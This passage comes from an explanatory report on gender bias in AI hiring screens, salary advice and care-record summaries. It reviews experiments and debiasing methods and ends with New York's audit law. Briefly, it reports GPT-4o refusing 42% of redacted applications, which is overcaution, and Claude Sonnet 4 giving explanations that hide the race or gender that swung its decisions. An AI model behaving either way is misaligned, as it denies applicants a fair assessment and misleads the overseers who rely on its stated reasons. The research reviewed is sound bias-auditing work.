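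The experiments also do not show how a model affects real hiring decisions. The Texas school district did not, as far as the researchers knew, use AI to assess applicants, and Gao and colleagues' candidates were fictional. A real employer may combine a model's score with a test result, set its own cut-off, or let recruiters overrule the model. If recruiters favour men, a model's slight preference for women might offset their bias, or they might ignore the model whenever it recommends a woman. An employer can run a name swap on its own prompt and job descriptions, which is a better guide to that model's bias than any published average, but it also has to examine its recruiters' decisions to learn how they respond to the model.

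## Differences by occupation, in pay advice and in written summaries

Most name-swap experiments report one average for all the jobs they cover. That average can be close to zero because a model treats women and men alike in every job, or because it favors men for some jobs and women for others. The small average gaps that Gao and colleagues measured in most recent models fit either explanation. Bommasani and colleagues had the same problem with pymetrics, where pooling the records hid racial gaps that appeared in individual positions.

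### How opposite gaps cancel out

Suppose a hospital group uses a model to screen 1,000 applicants for electrician jobs and 1,000 for nursing jobs. Men are 90% of the electrician applicants, women are 90% of the nursing applicants, and all the applicants are equally good. In each occupation, the model advances 50% of applicants of the majority gender and 45% of applicants of the minority gender.

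| | Women applying | Women advanced | Men applying | Men advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 100 | 45 | 900 | 450 |
| Nurse | 900 | 450 | 100 | 45 |
| Together | 1,000 | 495 | 1,000 | 495 |

Overall, the model advances 49.5% of women and 49.5% of men, which is statistical parity. But a woman who applies to be an electrician is five percentage points less likely to advance than an equally good man, and a man who applies to be a nurse is at the same disadvantage. This is easy to miss in the average because most people in the example apply for jobs in which their own gender is common, and only the 100 women and 100 men who don't are disadvantaged.

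The model also makes each occupation more segregated. Women are 10% of the applicants for electrician jobs and 9.1% of those who advance. A second screen with the same gap would reduce their share to 8.3%. Giving every woman a few extra points would not fix this, because it would help the female electricians but put the male nurses further behind.

### Six models and 98 occupations

In *Automating inequality?* (PNAS, 16 November 2026), Kenza Elass, Germain Gauthier and colleagues at Bocconi University in Milan looked for this pattern. They tested six models (Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1, GPT 5.4, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2) on 98 occupations in the American labour market, according to Antipov (2026) in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, written for the Russian technology site SecurityLab.

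The researchers had the models write 35,280 résumés, 60 per model for each occupation, rather than starting with finished applications, as a name-swap experiment does. They assigned each applicant's gender at random in the prompt. The models then scored the applicants' suitability and recommended a salary.

The researchers registered their basic design in May 2024 as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024). They planned to compare résumés written for a woman, a man and someone of unstated gender, and then to compare how often the models passed them. Registering a plan makes it harder to search for a striking result afterwards, but most of the tested models did not exist at that point, so the registration could not fix the choice of models. Its public outcomes cover only résumé content and screening rates, so the later findings on pay are less protected against selective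 reporting.

### Separating the writing from the scoring

A woman who uses a language model to write her résumé, and then applies to an employer who uses one to read it, can lose twice. The first model may describe her in weaker terms, and the second may give her a lower score for the same description. To tell these apart, a researcher has to attach each gender to each kind of text. The scores below are invented, for an applicant to a job that few women do:

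| | Scored as a man | Scored as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé written for a man | 80 | 79 |
| Résumé written for a woman | 79 | 78 |

If *S*(*w*, *g*) is the score of a résumé written for gender *w* and presented as belonging to gender *g*, the total gap splits into two parts:

*S*(man, man) − *S*(woman, woman) = [*S*(man, man) − *S*(man, woman)] + [*S*(man, woman) − *S*(woman, woman)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the stated gender while keeping the text the same, as a name swap does, and the second is the effect of changing the text while keeping the stated gender the same. Each equals one point here, so a name swap would detect only half of the gap. An employer who hid applicants' gender would remove the difference between the columns but not between the rows.

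In the Bocconi experiment, the models scored the same document differently when the researchers changed the stated gender. The models also worded documents differently for women and men, and this affected the scores. Antipov reports that the women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion.

The researchers deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a separate program to guess from the remaining words whether a model had written the résumé for a woman or a man. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. As Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out, the figure applies to text that models invented. It does not measure how well an employer could identify a real applicant's gender, or prove that a screening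 model uses the clues. The evidence that screening models use them is the effect of the wording on the scores.

The writing improved when the researchers gave the model details of the applicant's education and experience. A model with few facts has to invent the rest, and may draw on stereotypes. So an applicant who gives a chatbot her work history should get a less stereotyped résumé than the experiment's basic version. But the extra detail did not remove the bias in scoring, which she can't control.

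### A penalty for whichever gender is in the minority

Across all 98 occupations, the average gap between women's and men's scores was close to zero. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold no more than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%.

A penalty of this size can decide the outcome for women near a cut-off. If an employer advances everyone who scores at least 80, and the model takes 2.7% off women's scores, every woman who would otherwise have scored between 80 and 82.2 fails. If 48 women in every 1,000 are in that range, the women's pass rate drops by 4.8 percentage points.

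When the researchers simulated the first round of screening in occupations where less than a tenth of workers are women, the share of women who advanced was 4.8 percentage points lower than the share of men. Whether a gap of that size breaches the four-fifths threshold depends on how many people pass. If 50% of men and 45.2% of women advance, the impact ratio is 0.90, which is above the threshold. If only 20% of men and 15.2% of women advance, the ratio is 0.76, which is below it.

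Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, draws a stronger conclusion than the results support in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions. He says that an AI can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. But if women are behind at one end of the range and ahead at the other, the gap probably shrinks to almost nothing somewhere in between, in occupations with a more even mix of women and men. He also warns, with better support, that a small difference can add up when software applies it automatically to thousands or millions of applications.

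The experiment cannot show how many people this has happened to, because its résumés were fictional, in English and aimed at American jobs, and no employer acted on the scores.

### The average and the slope

Two features of a model's behaviour are easy to confuse, and a simple formula separates them. For any occupation, let the gap be the women's score minus the men's:

gap = *a* + *b* × (women's share of the occupation − 50%)

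The number *a* is the gap in an evenly mixed occupation, and *b* is how quickly the gap moves in women's favour as women's share of the workforce rises. A model with a positive *b* follows the existing division of labour, whatever its *a*. If the Bocconi gaps lay on a straight line, women's scores would rise by about 0.6% relative to men's for every ten-percentage-point increase in women's share, and the gap would be zero near an even split. The real pattern may be less regular.

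In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Sugat and Rochana Chaturvedi (2025) found a similar pattern across occupations, but a much less favourable average for women. They used 332,044 real online job postings from India to ask several medium-sized open models, which anyone can download, whether an equally qualified woman or man should get the interview. Most of the models tended to favour men, especially for better-paid work. They chose women less often in male-dominated occupations and more often in those associated with women. The models' choices also followed traditional gender associations in the wording of the advertisements.

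The models differed widely in how often they chose the woman overall. Gemma chose her for 87.3% of postings, Ministral for 1.4%, and Llama 3.1, the most balanced, for 41%. The extremes partly reflect the forced choice between equally qualified candidates, which can magnify a faint preference, as in Rozado's comparisons. The variation across occupations is harder to explain this way, because the question took the same form for a welder as for a nurse.

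Human employers behave in much the same way. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, reanalysed experiments from many countries in which researchers had sent employers matched applications from women and men. Being a woman lowered an applicant's chances in occupations dominated by men, which tend to pay better, and raised them in occupations dominated by women. In their large experiment on American firms, Kline, Rose and Walters found no significant gap between women and men overall, but some companies clearly favoured men and others favoured women. An employer who replaces recruiters with a language model may therefore keep the same pattern, though differences in callbacks and in model scores are not on a common scale, so comparing them would not show whether recruiters or models are more biased.

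Carrasco Farré suggests that opposite gaps explain why earlier studies of language models contradicted one another, and they probably do explain some of the disagreement. For example, Gaebler and colleagues found that models preferred women for teaching jobs in Texas. Most American schoolteachers are women, so a model with no overall preference could have produced that result. But Rozado covered 70 professions and all 22 models still preferred women, so some models also have a positive *a*.

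The slope has exceptions. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), who tested CVs for six kinds of job in Mexico, found a bias in favour of women for chief financial officer, which is not a stereotypically female job. JobFair found men at a disadvantage in construction. An employer cannot work out the direction of a model's bias just by looking up how many women do the job.

In a 2024 seminar abstract, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, the Bocconi researchers (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues) had reported that leading models discriminated against women, especially in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations, and that the bias grew when models both wrote and screened the applications. By 2026 the average penalty for women had almost disappeared, and men faced a penalty in occupations dominated by women. The most likely reason is that the models are newer, since GPT 5.4 and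 several of the others did not exist in 2024. If so, developers have brought the average penalty towards zero, but the bias still varies with the share of women in an occupation.

### Telling the model to be fair

Many employers would try to correct such a bias by adding a sentence to the prompt. The Bocconi researchers tested two such instructions. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to SMC España, regardless of occupation.

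That increase is about seven times the penalty against women in the most male-dominated jobs. In nursing or childcare, it would have added to an advantage women already had. Such an instruction changes *a* but not *b*, so it cannot help female electricians without hurting male nurses. It is less clear why the neutral instruction failed. The bias may lie in many small associations between jobs and traits, which a general request does not identify. A later section covers other prompts that researchers have tried.

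### Pay advice

When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the six models recommended on average about 1.6% less pay for women than for comparable men, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The gap reached about $186, or 3.7%, in occupations where women's and men's actual earnings differ most.

This difference is much smaller than the actual pay gap, but it can last. If a woman and a man each ask for the salary the model suggests to them and get it, she starts on $79 a month less. If both then receive raises of 3% a year, she will have earned about $10,900 less after ten years. Antipov notes that she may take the suggestion as an objective valuation of her work, with no way of knowing that the model would have suggested a higher figure to a man.

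A model could arrive at the lower figure by correctly learning what women in her occupation earn, and the figure might even be an accurate forecast of her salary. It is still harmful as advice, because what she asks for helps determine what she is paid, and later models then learn from her lower salary. The Austrian employment service defended its formula as an accurate description of a harsh labour market, and that defence had the same weakness.

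When prompts indicated gender by a first name instead of stating it, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 recommended higher pay for them. A woman asking for advice therefore can't correct for the bias by adding a standard percentage, because with some models the adjustment would be in the wrong direction.

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* compares the opening salary figures that four versions of ChatGPT recommended for new hires. The researchers sent each version 98,800 prompts, some written as the employee and others as the employer, and varied the person's gender, university and degree subject. Recommendations for women and men differed significantly in all four versions, but by less than recommendations for graduates of different universities or subjects. The largest differences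 were between versions of ChatGPT and between the two sides of the negotiation. Which version a woman uses may therefore change her advice more than her gender does, although only the effect of gender systematically gives women and men different advice.

Researchers at Harvard and MIT analysed 86,000 AI responses and found that the same candidate received very different salary advice depending on gender, according to Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026).

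Comparing women with men can also miss unequal treatment among women. According to the ChatGPT paper, one audit found no gender bias in GPT-3.5 but also found discrimination by pregnancy status. Few applicants mention a pregnancy, so even a heavy penalty for it would barely change the average for women.

### What models write about women and men

When a recruiter asks for a summary of candidates rather than a shortlist, the adjectives in it can convey a stereotype even if every fact is correct. Keita and colleagues inserted such wording on purpose, but other experiments have examined the wording models choose on their own.

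Researchers in Turin asked GPT-5 to suggest jobs for 24 invented Italian graduates under 35, whose profiles were balanced by gender, age, experience and field. The job titles and industries it proposed for women and men did not differ significantly, but the adjectives it used did. It tended to call the women emotional and empathetic and the men strategic and analytical. With only about a dozen profiles of each gender, the test could have missed a moderate difference in the jobs, so the finding about adjectives is better supported than the finding of no difference in job titles.

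In a second study, the Turin group had generative models produce descriptions and pictures of ideal candidates. The pictures showed women in more approachable postures and men in more assertive roles. The researchers conclude that the models both reflect and amplify the biases in their training data. As the story-writing tests on OLMo suggested, a picture of an imagined candidate is weak evidence of how the same model would score a real one, but such pictures and descriptions matter if an employer uses them to advertise a job.

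Age can make the gender difference larger. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (*Nature*, 2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan reported that online images and videos show women as younger than men, most of all in occupations with high status and pay. To test whether ChatGPT does the same, they had it write tens of thousands of résumés for 54 occupations under women's and men's names. It made the women younger than the men, with more recent graduation dates and less work experience. When it evaluated résumés, it gave the highest ratings to older men.

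These two steps reinforce each other, like the writing and scoring in the Bocconi experiment. If one model invents a shorter career for a woman, the next has an apparently sound reason to rank her lower. Comparing candidates with equal experience would not reveal a problem with that ranking. The danger is smallest when an applicant enters her own dates and greatest when someone asks for a typical profile, for instance to draft a job description or create training examples for another program.

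Most of the evidence on whether adjectives affect careers comes from letters written by people. Bocconi University's *When Your Career Is Decided by Adjectives* describes research on academic reference letters, in which senior men used more stereotyped language than female colleagues did. Candidates whose letters made them stand out were more likely to get a place at a top university, while those praised mainly for hard work were less likely to. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for scientific quality. However, referees may know things about a candidate that a publication record doesn't show, so some of the link between wording and placement could reflect real ability.

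Rewriting a woman's application in the style typical of men's is not a safe remedy either, because she may be penalized for that style as well as for a feminine one. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* reviews past research that found women who used less feminine language in cover letters were less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs. It also cites evidence that employers infer gender from other signals when a résumé has no name.

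### Summaries of care records

A summary that makes a job applicant sound capable and independent helps her, but in social care, describing an older person the same way can cause them to lose help they need.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested language models for gender bias when summarising care records. He took the real records of 617 older people from a London council and made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped. The models then summarised both versions.

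Rickman compared two open models released in 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, with two from 2019, BART and T5. He used almost 30,000 pairs of summaries to measure how positive or negative the language was, count particular words and compare the themes. Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure. The 2019 models showed some, and Gemma showed the most.

Gemma's summaries of men focused more on physical and mental health problems and described them more directly, with words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex". Its summaries of women more often downplayed their needs. One summary described an 84-year-old man who lived alone and had a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. When the gender in the record was changed, the summary described a woman who was independent and able to look after herself despite her limitations.

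In England, describing someone as "unable" rather than "able" to do something can directly affect their entitlement to care. Councils must consider whether a person's condition leaves them unable to achieve at least two of a list of everyday outcomes, such as washing, dressing and preparing food, and whether this significantly affects their wellbeing. A social worker who reads that a woman manages her personal care may see no reason to ask how long it takes her or whether she has fallen in the bath. Because councils allocate care according to need, Rickman warns that summaries that understate women's needs could lead to women receiving less care.

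Rickman did not follow the summaries into care decisions, so the study does not show that any woman lost support. A social worker who knows the woman or reads the full file can correct the impression. But councils use summaries to save reading time, and a busy social worker who reads only that an 84-year-old is independent will not learn that her record also described poor mobility. The problem is avoidable, since Llama 3, one of the two 2024 models, summarised the same records without it. A council can run Rickman's swap on its own files before choosing a model.

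## Tests of ways to reduce the bias

An employer or agency that finds a gender gap in its system can switch to another model or try to correct the one it has. Researchers have tested changing the prompt, hiding names, editing the model's internal numbers, using a model trained for hiring, and having a person review the output. Each method has reduced a gap in at least one test but has also failed in a different way.

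### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore gender. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* points out that this approach is weak because it relies on the model's own implicit understanding of bias.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested two additions to a hiring prompt on seven models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. One was an instruction to give reasons. The other was an instruction to uphold "company values of diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly. The models read 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns and were asked whether to hire the person, how qualified the person was, and how much to pay.

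Neither addition reliably reduced the gender differences, and the diversity line seems to have widened the hiring gap, which already favored women in most models. Without that line, GPT-3.5's hiring decisions for women's and men's names differed with a p-value of 0.012, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 1% of the time. With the line, the p-value fell far below one in a billion. The p-value fell in five of the six models tested with these names, and because the number of requests stayed the same, this suggests that the gaps grew. Under one of the modified prompts, a version of Llama 2 was up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man.

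The additions worked best on pay, where most of the models favoured men. This may be because a line about diversity pushes every answer towards women, which narrows a gap that favours men but widens one that favours women. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

The paper measures bias as one minus the p-value, which obscures much of this. The large change in GPT-3.5 moves its score only from 0.988 to 1.000. An unbiased model would score about 0.5 on average, not zero, because its p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 by chance. The paper's count of "successful" trials is therefore a poor guide to whether a prompt helped.

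Hoffstedde and colleagues tried a more explicit instruction on newer models. They told each model, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. Women's average lead fell from 0.162 to 0.137 points out of ten, a change that could be due to chance. Relative to the spread of scores, the lead fell by about half in DeepSeek-V3 and by about a quarter in GPT-4o, but it rose in Llama 3.3 70B. The results are compatible with anything from a 40% reduction to a slight increase, so the instruction may help a little. A request for neutrality also changed almost nothing in the Bocconi experiment.

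*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of wordings. The models screened real résumés for a highly selective computing job at Meta and gave brief reasons before answering. The table shows how many percentage points higher the interview rate was for women than for men with the same résumés.

| Instruction | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
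|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder that discrimination is illegal | 2.3 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Warning not to favour or disfavour any group | 7.2 | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| Advice to check for hidden assumptions | 3.6 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Long statement on equal opportunity | 0.0 | 3.6 | 14.0 |

The long statement worked best for Claude and GPT-4o but left Gemini with the largest gap in the table. An employer therefore can't assume that wording that worked for one model will work for another. Every run included one of the four instructions, so the results don't show how much any of them helped compared with no instruction.

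### Why simpler tests missed the bias

The same four instructions had looked successful in a simpler test, in which the prompt contained almost nothing about the employer. In that test, Mistral Small 24B, a model that anyone can download, selected women and men for interviews at rates within one percentage point of each other. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's name, the job's locations and text about the company's culture from its careers page, the rate for women was 4 to 11 percentage points higher than the rate for men, depending on the instruction. The prompt still lacked a detailed job description, which might change the results again.

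The gender gap probably arose partly because the models became stricter, which left more candidates near the borderline. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test and 40% once it had the company text. But strictness can't fully explain the gap, because Gemma-2 27B also became stricter, with acceptances falling from 95% to 80%, and developed hardly any gap. The researchers suspected the diversity language on Meta's page, but the bias remained when they deleted it.

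Reading the model's explanations did not help detect the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either. In one case, it accepted Tamika Williams on the grounds that her government experience was transferable, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mainly in government.

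### Hiding names and pronouns

Redaction removes the name before the application reaches the model. Hoffstedde and colleagues used an OpenAI program that replaces personal details with placeholders. It replaced every name, and women's lead of 0.139 points shrank by 0.135 points.

The women's and men's versions differed only in the name, so without it the model received the same text twice. The result was therefore almost inevitable. It confirms that the filter works and that the name had caused the gap, but it can't show how the model would treat real women and men, whose résumés differ in other ways.

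Redaction also caused GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the redacted applications, apparently because the placeholder set off its safety filter. An employer whose software treated missing scores as low would have rejected those applicants without assessing them.

Clues to gender elsewhere in a résumé may each be weak, but together they can be strong evidence. Suppose half the applicants are women, and that a certain hobby, degree subject and turn of phrase are each twice as common on women's résumés as on men's. If the three are unrelated within each gender, the odds that someone with all of them is a woman are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, a chance of 89%. This is how a program in the Bocconi experiment could identify the intended gender of 81% of résumés without names or pronouns. An employer could delete hobbies without losing much useful information, but deleting degrees and descriptions of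 past work would remove the evidence it needs to choose between applicants.

Karvonen and Marks showed that models act on such clues when they point to race. They added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés, using either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Mistral's interview rate was 4 to 13 points higher for the Black colleges, though a college may also signal other things, such as prestige. Karvonen and Marks did not test women's colleges, the clue for which Amazon's abandoned models marked résumés down.

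### Editing the model's internal numbers

A developer can try to remove gender from the model's calculations instead of hiding it from the model. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, which it revises in stages called layers. Karvonen and Marks looked for the pattern in those numbers that changes with gender.

The researchers ran each model on invented decision scenarios about women and men, and averaged the lists of numbers for each gender at every layer. They subtracted the men's average from the women's to get a direction, the combination of changes that leads from the typical list for a man to that for a woman. They rescaled this direction so that numbers that vary a lot for other reasons would not dominate it. Then they measured how far along it each gender's average lay and took the midpoint.

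When the model later reads a résumé, the program moves every list to that midpoint:

new *v* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Here *v* is the list, *u* is the direction, scaled to length one, and *b* is the midpoint. Suppose men average 2 along the direction and women average 6, so the midpoint is 4. A list at 5.5 from a woman's résumé and a list at 2.5 from a man's both move to 4. The rest of the list, which should include information about the person's experience, stays the same. The researchers applied the same edit for race at the same time.

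The table gives the results of the test with Meta's company text, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means men were ahead.

| Model | Women's lead before | Women's lead after | All candidates interviewed before | All candidates interviewed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.3 points | −0.5 points | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 2.6 points | 0.7 points | 53.5% | 67.0% |
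| Gemma-3 27B | 2.0 points | 1.1 points | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.8 points | 2.4 points | 39.7% | 32.9% |

The edit removed about two-thirds of the largest gap. In Mistral, the interview rate fell from 43% to 34% for women and from 36% to 32% for men. The edit also reduced the effect of clues that redaction misses. It cut Mistral's average gap between the colleges from 7.6 points to about 1, even though the researchers had built the race direction from scenarios that stated or implied race directly.

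But the edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. Gemma-3 12B's interview rate rose by 13.5 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain this one. Before the edit, the model's highest interview rate for any group was about 59%, for Black candidates. Afterwards, the rates for women, men, Black and white candidates were all about 67%, so the edit must have affected something besides the difference between groups.

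Averages also hide some failures. Women's lead in Gemma-3 12B grew from 3.6 points to 5.4 under the advice to check for hidden assumptions. A lead of half a point for women became a lead of about 3 points for men under the long statement on equal opportunity. The test used only 111 résumés, all from information technology, so a few changed decisions can move a rate by a point or two.

General ability declined only slightly in most models. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, fell by between 0.1 and 1.1 points in three of the models and by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. A bigger obstacle is that an employer can edit a model it has downloaded, but not one that it uses through another company's servers, such as GPT or Claude. Later research has looked for the individual units inside a model that respond to demographic details, but *Fairness Pruning* tested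 this only on models with up to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 24 billion in Mistral Small.

### Models built for hiring

An employer could also buy a model trained on hiring records instead of using a general language model. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest published case for this. It compared Match Score, one such model sold by the hiring-software company Eightfold, with nine general models. All four authors worked for Eightfold.

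The researchers used about 10,000 real pairings of a candidate with a job, and removed names and other personal details before giving the data to any model. They counted a candidate as successful if he or she had reached an on-site interview, an offer or a job. Match Score had an 85% chance of ranking a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, compared with 77% for the best language models. To compare groups, the researchers treated everyone who scored at or above a model's median as selected.

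| Model | Gender impact ratio | Lowest impact ratio by race | Lowest by race and gender together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| o3-mini | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Match Score had the fairest results for race but not for gender, although the paper presents it as the fairest model overall. GPT-4o selected women and men at almost identical rates, while Match Score selected 64.2% of women and 59.9% of men. All nine language models were also above the four-fifths threshold for gender. This evidence gives employers much more reason to switch to Match Score if they are worried about race than if they are worried only about gender, where they have little reason to switch.

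Several features of the test favoured the company's product. Match Score had learned from earlier hiring outcomes, whereas the language models received only a prompt. If recruiters saw the Match Score when deciding whom to interview, a high score may have helped to cause the success it predicted. The cut-off was also generous. Match Score selected about six in ten candidates, and a ratio measured at that level is weak evidence for what would happen if an employer interviewed one in twenty. The researchers knew who had succeeded but did not report how often each model rejected women and men who went on to do well.

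An outside test would need a researcher who takes no money from the company and can run the model freely. The candidates should come from employers that did not use Match Score, and the label should reflect performance at work more closely than a recruiter's decision does. The researcher should also report results for each kind of job, at the cut-offs employers use, because the pymetrics records showed that pooling jobs can hide gaps.

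### People who see a biased recommendation

Employers often respond to concerns about bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. The largest experiment on whether people correct a biased system is *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Washington, which recruited 528 people online to choose applicants for 16 kinds of job. It tested race among male candidates, not gender.

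In each round, a participant saw the résumés of five men. Two were white, two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one was unsuited to the job. The participant had four minutes to pick three candidates. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to pick two men from one pair and one from the other. The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves so they could control how biased the advice was.

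Without advice, participants choosing for well-paid jobs picked mostly white candidates 49% of the time. That share rose to 90% when the program recommended only the two white men, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other two candidates. When the program's bias was milder, participants' choices matched its recommendations so closely that the difference was not significant.

Participants mostly followed the program's recommendations even when it recommended nobody from one group. This is less reassuring than the lead author, Kyra Wilson, suggested when she said in a press release quoted by HR Dive, a trade publication, that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". However, the four candidates were equally good, so anyone who trusted the program at all might have used it to break the tie. The experiment shows how reviewers can pass on a program's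 bias when candidates are close, but not whether they would choose a clearly worse candidate because a program recommended him.

Taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates may have reduced the effect of stereotypes. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it first chose candidates who went against the usual stereotypes about 13% more often, but no single comparison between the groups was statistically significant, so the result is promising but not established. Experience of hiring made no clear difference. Doubting the program did not reliably stop it from influencing people. Among participants who said its advice was unimportant, choices still shifted by 49% on average when the program's extreme bias ran against the usual stereotypes, and by only 4% when it agreed with them.

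### Recruiters at a Danish job site

Professional recruiters with more freedom seem to do better. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies for which recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job site, looked for candidates. Kaya works for Jobindex. For each job, a program recommends 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. A recruiter can look through this list and then search for more people, or ignore the list and only search. The search results hide names, photographs and gender. Recruiters contact about 23 people per job, and Jobindex does not know who was eventually hired.

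The researchers calculated the share of women in the database who were selected and divided it by the share of men who were selected. They took gender from the person's own record or inferred it from the first name.

| Who made the selection | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The program's top recommendations, with no recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiter searching alone | 0.81 |
| Recruiter choosing from the program's list | 0.79 |
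| Recruiter searching after seeing the list | 0.88 |
| Choices from the list and the later search together | 0.85 |

Recruiters who used the list reduced its imbalance when they chose whom to contact. The ratio was 0.65 among the candidates they viewed on the list and 0.79 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention to each candidate leads to fairer choices. They also conclude that recruiters and the program together are fairer than either alone.

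The evidence for the second conclusion is weak because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the job's industry and difficulty. The two sets of jobs differed even in the program's own recommendations, which recruiters did not influence. The program's ratio was 0.71 for jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.70 for all jobs, which implies about 0.68 where they didn't use it. This gap of about 3 points is equal to most of the 4-point difference between recruiters with and without the list. A fair test would assign jobs to the two methods at random.

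The ratios also compare the people selected with everyone in the database, whatever their occupation. If Jobindex has more vacancies for electricians than for nurses, women's ratio will be below one even when everybody treats them fairly. Comparisons within each occupation gave mixed results. The ratio for the people recruiters contacted was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, but 1.39 for executives and 2.43 for medical secretaries. Women were ahead in 13 of 87 categories.

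The recruiters could choose freely from 100 recommendations and then look elsewhere, whereas the American participants had five résumés and four minutes. Reviewers can correct a bias more easily when they have time and other candidates to consider. Kaya and Bogers also cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality program, a result he linked to people "falling asleep at the wheel" when a program seems good. In another study they cite, giving people lists balanced by gender reduced bias in some professions, but not in those where people strongly preferred one gender.

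Deferring to a program is harmful only when the program is more biased than the person. In the recruitment experiment by Avery and colleagues described earlier, evaluators stopped marking women down once they saw the AI's scores.

### When one gap closes and another opens

Whether a result counts as a success depends on which gap the evaluator measures, and the following three cases would all look successful to someone who checked only the intended result. In Eightfold's comparison, GPT-4o was the fairest model by gender but failed the four-fifths test by race. The diversity line in the ChatGPT study seems to have helped women on pay but also added to their lead in hiring. Amsterdam's developers evened out errors by nationality on their test data but widened a gap for parents.

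Even a single gap can narrow without helping either group. After the edit to Mistral, women's lead shrank by two-thirds, but the interview rates imply that about 90 fewer women and 46 fewer men in every 1,000 would get an interview. Men, whom the bias had disadvantaged, would therefore be worse off. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to fill the empty places, and its method could restore or reverse the gap.

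An employer could guard against this by deciding in advance which groups and occupations to compare, how large a gap it will accept in each, and how much accuracy it will give up. It could then run the old and new systems on the same applicants and examine those whose result changed. If most of those who lost an interview were well qualified, the remedy has harmed qualified applicants even if the average gap is now zero. Deciding who is well qualified again requires a label, and the employer's own past decisions may be the least reliable one.

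## What the law requires and what bias audits catch

Most employers can decide whether and how to test their hiring software. But New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires some employers to measure the gap between women and men and publish the result.

### How a New York audit works

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people who apply for a job or promotion in the city. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for complying. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also give applicants a notice, which according to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* covers the qualifications the tool evaluates, the data it uses and how to request an alternative process. Fines run up to $500 for a first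 violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the tool advances 120 of the women and 150 of the men:

impact ratio for women = 12% / 15% = 0.80

The ratio is exactly four-fifths, so it does not count as a warning sign. If the tool had advanced 119 women, the ratio would have been 0.79. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.50 may keep using the tool, although rejected women could cite the figure in a lawsuit under other laws.

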